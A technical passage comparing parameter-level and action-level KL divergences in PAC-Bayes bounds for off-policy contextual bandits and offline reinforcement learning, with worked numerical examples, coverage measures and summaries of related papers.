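The PAC-Bayes certificates above penalize the parameter-level KL, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, while the fine-tuning penalty is an action-level KL. Drawing a rule from $P$ or $Q$ and following it gives the policies $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$, respectively. The action-level KL is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_P(\cdot\mid x))$ over contexts $x$. The two KLs can be equal or differ by a factor of many thousands.

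### The action-level KL is never the larger

Fix a context $x$. Every rule $h$ picks exactly one action there, so we can draw a rule from $Q$ in two stages. We first draw an action $a$ from $\pi_Q(\cdot\mid x)$, then draw a rule from among those that pick $a$, with probabilities $Q(h\mid a)$. The same works for $P$. So for any rule $h$ with $h(x)=a$,

$$\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}=\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid x)}{\pi_P(a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{Q(h\mid a)}{P(h\mid a)}.$$

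Taking logarithms and averaging over $Q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_P(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\sum_a\pi_Q(a\mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The last sum is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and the action-level KL is at most the parameter-level KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same function to draws from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. Here the function maps a rule to the action it picks in $x$, and London and Sandler define a policy by applying this function to a randomly drawn rule. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the inequality holds both on average and in the context where the policy has changed most.

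If a learned policy is 20 nats from $\pi_P$ in even one context (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), its PAC-Bayes penalty is therefore at least 20. A small action-level KL doesn't guarantee a small penalty, because the last sum adds any change in the choice among rules that agree in this context and may differ in others. In an earlier example, two mixtures of four rules produced the same policy but had a divergence of 0.08, all of which came from this sum.

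### One context

If there is only one context and the rules are simply the actions, each action has a single rule behind it. The last sum is zero and the two divergences are equal. Flynn and colleagues work through this case with the logging policy as the prior. Writing $\hat V(a)$ for the IPS estimate of always taking action $a$, the learner maximizes

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\hat V(a)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

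and the solution is $\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\lambda\hat V(a)}$. This has the form of the fine-tuning objective. Flynn and colleagues point out that several standard reinforcement-learning algorithms rest on the same principle, among them Proximal Policy Optimization, which developers often use to fine-tune language models. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence is a constant minus the policy's entropy, and the objective becomes the familiar one that rewards a policy for varying its actions.

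Even in this case, the bound behind the objective subtracts a further term, $\lambda/(8n\epsilon^2)$, where $1/\epsilon$ is the largest importance weight that any candidate policy can have. The KL term does not measure the size of the weights, so the bound has to account for them through $\epsilon$.

### Many contexts

Now take a table of $N$ contexts, with a prior and a posterior that each draw the action for every context independently. The probability of a rule is a product over contexts, its logarithm is a sum, and so

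$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_P(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

A policy that moves by an average of 0.1 nats per context over 10,000 contexts has a parameter-level KL of 1,000 nats. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the square-root form of the bound gives a margin of 0.22 on the rescaled loss for 1,000 nats, compared with 0.02 for 0.1 nats. If the prior is independent across contexts, choosing a different posterior can't reduce this margin, because the independent posterior has the smallest KL of all the mixtures that produce a given policy.

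The large penalty makes sense because 10,000 records spread over 10,000 contexts leave about one per context, which is little evidence for changing what the policy does there. The margin depends on the KL divergence divided by $n$, which here is the average action-level KL divided by the number of records per context.

A prior that correlates actions across contexts can greatly reduce the penalty. Suppose there are 20 actions and 10,000 contexts, and the data favour action 1 in every context. Under an independent uniform prior, the rule "always take action 1" has a penalty of $10{,}000\log 20\approx29{,}957$ nats. Now suppose that, with probability 1/2, the prior draws one action uniformly and uses it in every context, and otherwise draws actions independently as before. This prior still produces the uniform policy, so the action-level KL is still $\log20\approx3.0$ nats in every context.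 But the rule now has a prior probability of about 1/40, so its penalty is only 3.7 nats. We therefore cannot compute the PAC-Bayes penalty from the policies alone.

Seldin and colleagues use a more general prior of this kind, which gives more probability to rules that concentrate on few actions. For any policy $\pi$ on $N$ contexts and $K$ actions, it guarantees

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;N\,I_\pi+K\log N+K\log K,\qquad I_\pi=\frac1N\sum_x\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar\pi\big),$$

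where $\bar\pi$ is the policy's own action distribution averaged over the contexts. $I_\pi$ is the mutual information between contexts and actions when all contexts are equally likely. As the formula shows, it is also an average action-level KL, measured from $\bar\pi$ instead of a policy fixed in advance. The other two terms pay for not having to name $\bar\pi$ beforehand.

The bound concerns regret, the shortfall from the best policy's value. If the logging policies give every action a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the gap between true and estimated regret after $n$ rounds is at most a constant times

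$$\sqrt{\frac{N\,I_\pi+K\log N+K\log K+\log(2m/\delta)}{n\,\epsilon}},$$

where $m$ grows only very slowly with $n$. (A different expression takes over when there are too few data.) So the bound scales with the square root of $N$ times the mutual information. With 10,000 contexts and 20 actions, a policy that ignores the context pays 244 nats, whatever its action distribution. A deterministic policy that uses all 20 actions equally often pays another 29,957.

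In a simulation with 100 contexts and 20 actions, the best action in each context produced a reward 60% of the time and the others 50%. When the same action was best in every context, the bound reached what Seldin and colleagues call meaningful values after a million rounds, or about 500 for each pair of context and action. By four million rounds, it had reached them in all the problems, including one in which each action was best in five contexts.

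### Parameter changes that leave the actions alone

The parameter-level KL can also be large when the policy has hardly changed in any context. For example, a policy for one context and two actions might have a single parameter, the score of the right action minus that of the wrong one. If the prior is a Gaussian centred at 10 and the posterior is one centred at 20, both with standard deviation 1, both policies take the right action more than 99.99% of the time. The action-level KL is then below 0.0001 nats, while the parameter-level KL is $10^2/2=50$ nats.

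Other parameter changes don't affect the policy at all. London and Sandler's image classifiers have a separate parameter vector for each class. Adding the same vector to all of them raises every score equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but logging policy regularization still penalizes the change. For softmax policies, London and Sandler bound the action-level KL by a multiple of the distance between the parameters, which guarantees that policies with nearby parameters behave similarly. Policies with distant parameters can also behave similarly.

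Neural networks have many more such redundancies. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with two weights and the output $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. Suppose each weight has a standard Gaussian prior and a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The parameter-level KL is 1 nat. Rescaling by 10 raises it to 99, and rescaling by 100 raises it to 9,999. A policy that uses this output as a score behaves identically in all three cases. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same freedom for every hidden unit of a feed-forward ReLU network.

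This part of the gap comes from how the rules are parameterized, and we can remove it. The change-of-measure step in the PAC-Bayes proof uses only the losses of the rules, so the theorem also holds with a KL divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights. That divergence is usually impossible to compute, so Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the rescaling of the prior and posterior that brings them closest together. In their experiments on image classifiers, this typically reduced the KL divergence to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

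Removing the redundancy still doesn't reduce the divergence to the action-level KL. In the table of 10,000 contexts, different rules are always different functions, so there is no redundancy to remove and the divergence remains 1,000 nats. The factor of $N$ reflects the number of separate things the learner has to get right.

### Overfitting and noisy weights

Keeping the learned policy close to the logging policy can stop a learner with many candidate policies from choosing one that fits noise in the data. It can also keep the importance weights small enough for accurate estimates. Overfitting and large weights can each occur without the other.

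Suppose a log has 1,000 records, each with a different context. The logging policy chose evenly between two actions, and each action earns a reward of 1 half the time in every context. The learner repeats the logged action wherever it earned a reward and switches to the other action elsewhere. About 500 records then contribute a weight of 2 and a reward of 1, so the IPS estimate is about 1.0, while the policy's true value is 0.5. The weights are small, at most 2, so the error is entirely due to overfitting. The action-level KL from the logging policy is at most $\log2\approx0.69$ in any context, so it barely reflects this overfitting. If the prior chooses actions uniformly and independently across contexts, the parameter-level KL is at least $1{,}000\log2\approx693$, and the square-root form of the bound subtracts 1.2 from the estimate.

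Suppose the analyst has a single candidate, fixed before seeing the data. A prior concentrated on that candidate makes the parameter-level KL zero, and there is nothing to overfit. But if the candidate always takes an action with propensity 0.01, its weights are 100 and the estimate is as noisy as in the worked case at the start, with a standard error of 0.22 from 1,000 records. Only better coverage would help, which means the logging policy would have to sample the candidate's actions more often.

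Gabbianelli and colleagues prove a bound in which the two problems appear as separate terms. Their learner uses the implicit exploration estimator with constant $\gamma$ and subtracts $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/(2\gamma n)$ from the estimate. Call the posterior it selects $\hat Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $Q^*$ satisfies

$$V(\pi_{Q^*})-V(\pi_{\hat Q})\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,P)+\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma n}+2\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi_{Q^*}),$$

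$$C_\gamma(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)+\gamma}\,\bar r(x,a).$$

The paper prints $\log(1/\delta)$, but the proof combines two inequalities that can each fail, so the term should be $\log(2/\delta)$. The proof follows the earlier argument for pessimism, and the coverage term enters only in the last step, which bounds how much the estimate for $Q^*$ can fall below its true value. Adding $\gamma$ to the propensities lowers the average estimate by exactly $\gamma\,C_\gamma(\pi)$, and this reduction is largest for policies whose rewards come from rarely logged actions.

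The KL term depends on the prior, and the coverage term depends on the logging policy. The table shows the bound on regret for 10,000 records, $\gamma=0.01$ and 95% confidence. The comparator always takes actions that earn 0.5 on average, so any entry above 0.5 is vacuous.

| KL divergence of the comparator from the prior | Comparator's actions have propensity 0.5 | Comparator's actions have propensity 0.01 |
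|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.54 |

Choosing a prior near the comparator reduces the KL term, but not the term that depends on how much the comparator's actions differ from the logging policy's. If the prior is centred on the logging policy, both terms tend to be small for policies near it, which may be why penalizing a change in parameters is easy to confuse with penalizing a change in actions.

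For a finite list of $M$ policies, $\log(2M/\delta)$ replaces the numerator of the first term, and the learner needs no added penalty. Under a uniform prior, every policy on the list has the same KL divergence, $\log M$, so subtracting it would leave their order unchanged. A longer list still loosens the bound, but staying near the logging policy does not offset this. The estimator handles the noisy weights. In this analysis, the KL penalty controls overfitting when the list is infinite or when some candidates should have higher prior probability than others.

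### Three measures of coverage

Papers on offline learning measure coverage in several ways. Gabbianelli and colleagues compare their $C_\gamma$ with an older ratio, the average of $1/\pi_0(a\mid x)$ over the actions the new policy takes. Huang and colleagues use the average importance weight over those actions, which equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ when the reference policy collected the data. The largest importance weight over all contexts and actions is a stricter measure. The table gives all three for a logging policy that takes a common action 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time.

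| New policy | Average inverse propensity | $1+\chi^2$ | Largest weight | Action-level KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the logging policy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the common action | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Even split | 50.5 | 25.3 | 50 | 1.61 |
| Always the rare action | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.61 |

The measures agree for deterministic policies but not in general. Gabbianelli and colleagues write that the average inverse propensity is smallest when the two policies are equal, but the second row has a lower value than the first. The chi-squared version is smallest when the policies are equal, so it is the more natural measure of distance from the logging policy.

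### A small action-level KL can hide poor coverage

Suppose the logging policy takes some action with probability 0.000001, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.01. For these two policies,

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx0.08,$$

$$\chi^2=\frac{0.01^2}{0.000001}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.999999}-1\approx100.$$

The action's importance weight is 10,000. A log with 10,000 records has a 99% chance of not containing the action. If the action appears once, with a reward of 1, that record adds 1.0 to the estimated value, the entire range of the reward. If the action were a million times rarer under the logging policy, the KL divergence would rise only to 0.22, but the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

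A small action-level KL limits how far the true value can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the values of two policies with rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.2 here, and the actual change cannot exceed 0.01. So if the logging policy was safe, a policy with a small KL divergence from it can't be a disaster. But this doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. If the action always earns a reward of 1, the estimate from 10,000 records has a standard error of about 0.1, ten times the largest possible change.

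Penalizing the action-level KL therefore doesn't prevent large importance weights. Huang and colleagues compare the policies that result from optimizing a known reward between 0 and $R$ under different penalties with coefficient $\beta$. The weights can reach about $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty, but they stay below a constant times $1+R/\beta$ when the penalty also includes a chi-squared term. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these expressions are about 22,000 and 11.

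Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, ask how many records a learner needs under each penalty. They assume that the logging policy is also the reference policy and measure success by the penalized objective, $\mathbb E[r]-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. They prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, some problems require a number of records proportional to

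$$\frac{\eta\,C^*}{\varepsilon}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, where $C^*$ limits the optimal policy's largest importance weight. The number also grows with the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. Coverage multiplies the data requirement even though the KL penalty is part of the objective. The algorithm they propose doesn't rely on the penalty for caution, either. It fits a reward model and lowers each prediction according to how poorly the data support it, and only then solves the KL-penalized problem.

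With a chi-squared penalty, the factor $C^*$ disappears and the learner can use the fitted rewards as they are. This is partly because the stronger penalty also keeps the optimal policy close to the logging policy, so the learner competes with an easier target. In simulations with two actions, poorer coverage increased the shortfall under the KL penalty but made no visible difference under the chi-squared penalty. On MNIST images, coverage mattered under the KL penalty mainly when data were scarce. Reversing the KL divergence does not remove the need for coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ and still states coverage of the target policy as a separate condition.

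### How large the coefficient should be

The theory also determines how heavily to weight the KL divergence. Gabbianelli and colleagues set $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, which makes the weight $1/(2\gamma n)=1/(2\sqrt n)$. In the bound that Flynn and colleagues use for the single-context case, the best weight also falls as $1/\sqrt n$ but is larger when importance weights can be large. London and Sandler's first objective puts a weight of $1/(\sigma^2\tau(n-1))$ on the squared distance between parameters, which is equivalent to a weight of $2/(\tau(n-1))$ on the KL divergence. The table compares these weights for rewards between 0 and 1.

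| Weight on the parameter-level KL | 100 records | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbianelli and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Flynn and colleagues, weights up to 100, KL of 5, 95% confidence | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| London and Sandler, $\tau=0.01$ | 2.02 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

The numbers differ widely, but all fall towards zero as data accumulate. Huang and colleagues' default coefficient for their chi-squared penalty also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

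These weights apply to the parameter-level KL, so they aren't directly comparable to the coefficient on an action-level KL. In the table of $N$ independent contexts, the parameter-level KL is $N$ times the average action-level KL, so a weight of $1/(2\sqrt n)$ on the parameter-level KL equals a weight of $N/(2\sqrt n)$ on the average action-level KL. With 100 contexts, the action-level weight is 0.5 at 10,000 records and 0.05 at a million. With 10,000 contexts, it is 50 and 5. If every new record brought a new, unrelated context, the weight would grow with the data, because the learner would have only one record per context.

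For a fixed set of contexts, the penalty shrinks as records accumulate because the rewards become known. Suppose a single context has two actions with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the prior is uniform, and the reward estimates are accurate. With the weight for 100 records, 0.05, the learned policy takes the better action 88% of the time. With the weight for 10,000 records, it does so almost always. If the weight were fixed at 0.1, the policy would take the better action only 73% of the time, even if both rewards were known exactly.

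## What changes when decisions come in sequences or data come in rounds?

In a contextual bandit, an action affects only its own reward. In reinforcement learning it also affects which states come next, so one unusual action can lead to states that rarely appear in the log. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logged data, and papers on it usually call the logging policy the behaviour policy.

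### Weights multiply, divergences add

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H$. Its probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the importance weight:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

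The learner therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works, but the weight is now a product of $H$ ratios, one per step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of about 13,800, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003.

The KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions is the average of $\log W$ under the new policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule:

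$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trajectories})=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the logging policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 at every step, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.55 in every state.

| Steps | Largest weight | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
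| 100 | 13,800 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | $2.5\times10^{41}$ | 21,000 | 5.0 |

The largest weight occurs only when the action is the same at every step, which almost never happens. The chi-squared divergence, which bounds the variance of IPS, grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the KL divergence grows linearly. Suppose a policy changes the action probabilities at each step by only five percentage points, and each trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and 1. A standard error of 0.1 could then require about two million trajectories of 1,000 steps. A standard remedy is to weight the reward at step $t$ by only the first $t$ ratios, because later actions cannot affect that reward. This helps with early rewards but not late ones.

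The chain rule averages over the states that the new policy visits. This can matter a great deal in sequential problems, though not in a bandit, where contexts have the same distribution under every policy. Suppose the logging policy takes a certain first action 1% of the time and the new policy takes it half the time. That action leads to 50 steps on which the policies differ by 2 nats each, and after any other first action they agree. The per-step divergences add up to 2.6 nats when averaged over logged trajectories and 51.6 nats when averaged over the new policy's trajectories.

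The parameter-level KL compares distributions over whole policies, so it does not grow with the number of steps. A PAC-Bayes bound for sequential decisions therefore has to account for the horizon $H$ elsewhere, in the range or the variance of the estimate. If we draw one policy from $Q$ at the start of each trajectory and keep it to the end, the data-processing inequality again makes the trajectory KL at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. If we draw a new policy at every step, the inequality bounds only the KL at each step, and the sum over the trajectory can be up to $H\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

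### PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement-learning problems have neither the bounded losses nor the independent data that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality requires. The earliest PAC-Bayes bounds for these problems also used priors over something other than policies.

Fard and Pineau (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, proved two bounds for problems with finitely many states. In the first, the prior ranges over models of the environment, that is, over transition probabilities. The learner draws a model from the posterior and follows the policy that would be best if the model were true. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected gap between that policy's estimated and true values is at most

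$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)+|S|\log2+\log|S|+\log n_{\min}}{(n_{\min}-1)\,k^2/2}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-sampled pair of state and action. The constant $k$ is only guaranteed to be at least $(1-\gamma)^2/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. In their second bound, the prior ranges over value functions, which predict the discounted total reward from each state and action.

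In Fard and Pineau's first experiment, there were ten states, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and no policy could have a return above 10. With 20 records per pair, a KL divergence of 5, 95% confidence and the guaranteed value of $k$, the margin is about 131, more than ten times that maximum. Fard and Pineau used more optimistic constants and used the bound to choose how heavily to weight the prior, so their experiments test how well the bound works for making that choice, not whether it can certify a policy's performance.

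*PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) extends the value-function bound to continuous states and to records that depend on one another. It uses data from the policy being evaluated, so it needs no importance weights. The experiments in both papers centred the prior for a new task on a value function learned from another task. They compared three weights on the prior: zero, the full weight that Bayes' rule would give it, and the weight that minimized the bound.

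| New task | Data only | Full Bayesian weight | Weight chosen by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, similar map (regret) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Grid world, different map (regret) | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Mountain Car, similar dynamics (squared error) | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Mountain Car, different rewards (squared error) | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 |

The prior influenced the bound where it was helpful and had almost no effect where it was misleading. But this prior contains knowledge from another task and has no connection with the policy that collected the data.

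More recent work reports bounds tight enough to be informative. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, trained policies for five simulated walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, froze them, and recorded 100 more episodes of each. They then fitted neural networks to predict the policy's discounted return. The prior is over the predictor's parameters, and the certificate bounds the predictor's squared error. For well-trained policies, the certified and actual errors had a correlation above 0.9 on almost all the tasks. Here too, the data come from the policy being evaluated, so the method measures how predictable a finished policy is but can't be used to evaluate a different policy from the same episodes.

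A prior over policy parameters, as in the bandit bounds, appears in the work of Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. For $T$ trajectories of $H$ steps, their margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The mixing time $\tau_{\mathrm{mix}}$ measures how many steps pass before the state of the process is nearly independent of where it started. With 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps, rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.99$, a KL divergence of 5 and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.5 if the mixing time is 10 and 65 if it is 1,000. The return lies between 0 and 100. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations in the rewards and states decay, and warn that an underestimate makes the certificate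 overconfident. They report informative certificates on four MuJoCo tasks, and describe the 2012 bound as practically vacuous at $\gamma=0.99$.

The theorem of Zitouni and colleagues assumes that rewards stay between 0 and $R_{\max}$ even after multiplication by the trajectory weights, which excludes the problem in the first table. Capping the weights at $M$ keeps the estimate conservative, as in a bandit, but weighted rewards can then reach $M$ times the original maximum, so the margin should grow at least in proportion to $M$. In practice, they normalize the weights to lie between 0 and 1. A normalized weight can exceed the raw one when the raw weights are small, so the argument for capping does not directly apply to normalization. Large weights are less of a problem in the experiments than in the theorem, because the policy at the centre of the posterior collects fresh trajectories for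 each certificate.

The largest models with non-vacuous bounds are language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with four billion parameters on questions whose answers a program can check. Their prior ranges over updates to the base model's parameters and gives an update that compresses to $C$ bits a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$. They treat the randomness of generation with the same Gumbel noise that London and Sandler used for softmax policies. With $m$ questions and $n$ sampled answers to each, the margin on accuracy is

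$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 456,285 mathematics questions and 64 answers to each, an update of 7,000 bits has a margin of about 0.08. To get updates this short, Zhu and colleagues trained a large set of adjustable parameters, then trained a tiny set to imitate the result and rounded each value in the tiny set to one of five levels. This made the update 14,796 times more compressible on average. Without that reduction, the same formula would give a margin of about 10.

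The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy by 9–51% in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and was within 6–11% of the accuracy the compressed model achieved. The model generates new answers to the training questions, so this bound needs no importance weights either. The first, large round of training used no KL penalty. The bound penalizes the final update's description length and does not limit how much the model's answers change.

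### Why offline methods stay near the behaviour policy

Most offline reinforcement learning has a different reason for caution. Many methods fit a value function $\hat Q(s,a)$ by moving each prediction towards a target, the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a').$$

The maximum tends to select actions whose values the function overestimates, and these are often actions that rarely or never appear in the log. Suppose every action has a true value of 0, and the fitted values of the ten actions in each state have independent errors with standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten is on average 0.15 too high. The learner copies this excess into the target for the preceding state, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the excesses accumulate to about 15. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and see that its value was lower, but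 an offline learner never gets that correction. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named this problem extrapolation error in 2019.

Behaviour-regularized methods respond by training the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $D$ may be a KL divergence or another distance. Some also subtract the penalty inside the target, so that the policy avoids actions leading to states where it would later have to depart from the log. Yifan Wu, George Tucker and Ofir Nachum compared the two forms in 2019. A simpler method, which Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu published in 2021, penalizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one.

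These methods are not PAC-Bayesian, because they have no prior over policies, they penalize changes in actions, and the user chooses $\alpha$ by experiment. The penalty would only do harm if $\hat Q$ were exact, but the argument for it is that $\hat Q$ is wrong in places the data do not cover.

Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang put this kind of caution on a firmer footing in 2021. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, needs a margin $\Gamma_t(s,a)$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in the fitted target for each state and action at step $t$. The learner subtracts the margin at every step as it works backwards from the end, and then takes the best action according to the reduced values. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

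$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_t(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is the bandit inequality for pessimism with the margins added up along the best policy's path, so the log has to cover the states and actions on that path. If the margin is 0.02 at each of ten steps on that path, the shortfall is at most 0.4.

This theorem is not PAC-Bayesian either, since it has no prior or posterior, and it has no KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The margin depends on how much evidence there is about an action, not on how likely the behaviour policy was to take it. For example, suppose a log contains a million visits to one state, and the behaviour policy took some action there 1% of the time. The 10,000 outcomes determine the action's mean reward to within about 0.014 at 95% confidence, so a pessimistic learner can switch to it safely.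 A policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the behaviour policy in that state, whether the log holds a hundred visits or a million.

### When each policy collects the next batch

A company that keeps retraining its recommender can fill gaps in the log by deploying new policies. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* studies this loop for contextual bandits. In round $k$, policy $\pi_k$ serves $m$ visitors. The learner adds their records to the earlier ones, weights each record by the propensity of the policy that collected it, and trains $\pi_{k+1}$ on all of them.

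The records are no longer independent, because each policy after the first depends on earlier rewards. The proof needs less than independence. Given everything that happened before round $k$, the policy $\pi_k$ is fixed, so the new batch multiplies the exponential quantity in the PAC-Bayes proof by a factor whose mean is 1. The running product is then a martingale. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 ever exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and it takes the place of Markov's inequality. In terms of rewards, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every round and every posterior at once,

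$$V(\pi_Q)\;\ge\;\hat V_\lambda(\pi_Q)-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda N_k},$$

where $\hat V_\lambda$ is the logarithmic smoothing estimate on all $N_k$ records so far.

A second algorithm estimates how much a policy improves on the average of the policies already deployed. It smooths $(w-1)\,r$ instead of $w\,r$. If the new policy and a deterministic logging policy agree everywhere, every weight is 1 and the estimated improvement is zero, with no noise from the rewards. This removes the variance term that keeps the first algorithm from learning faster as its policies improve. The first algorithm's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{mk}$, and the second's as $1/(\sqrt m\,k^\alpha)$ for any chosen $\alpha$ below 1, although the constant grows as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The faster rate requires every deployed policy to keep some minimum probability on the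 best action, and the best action to be clearly better than the rest in some fraction of contexts.

The experiments turned image labels into a bandit problem in which the right label earned a reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%. They started from a uniform policy and varied the number of rounds while keeping the total number of records fixed. The table gives the final policy's average reward, which cannot exceed 0.8.

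| Rounds | MNIST, first algorithm | MNIST, second | CIFAR-100, first | CIFAR-100, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR-100, splitting the same budget into 100 rounds more than doubled the reward, while changing the estimator had a much smaller effect. With 100 possible labels, 99% of the records a uniform policy collects show wrong answers, and only a new deployment can change that proportion.

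Such a loop can work without a prior. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) presents a pessimistic method that is not PAC-Bayesian. It updates the policy after every decision and penalizes the average of $(w-1)^2$, with the weights $w$ capped. Without the cap, this average estimates the chi-squared divergence from the policies that collected the data. For simple classes of policies, the total regret over $T$ decisions grows only as $\log^2T$ if the chi-squared divergence between the best policy and the current one shrinks in proportion to the current one's shortfall.

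### Moving the centre of the prior

Both algorithms in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* keep the prior centred on the first policy, $\pi_0$, in every round. Recentring it on the latest policy would make each update a small step, but a prior centred on a logging policy is not valid for the records that policy was trained on. The new prior would therefore be valid only for the records that the latest policy goes on to collect.

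Whether recentring tightens the bound depends on the path the updates take. Suppose there are ten rounds of 5,000 records, the distributions are Gaussians of equal width, and each update moves the centre by four standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 8 per update.

- If all ten moves go in the same direction, the final policy is 800 nats from $\pi_0$. That is 0.016 nats per record over the pooled log, against 0.0016 for the last move over the last batch.
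- If each move is at right angles to the others, the total is 80 nats and the two figures are equal.
- If the policy stops moving after the first round, the fixed prior is better. Its divergence stays at 8 nats while the pooled log keeps growing, and the recentred bound still has the $\log(1/\delta)$ term over a single batch.

Recentring also discards nine tenths of the records, which makes the reward estimate about three times as noisy if the policies cover the actions equally well.

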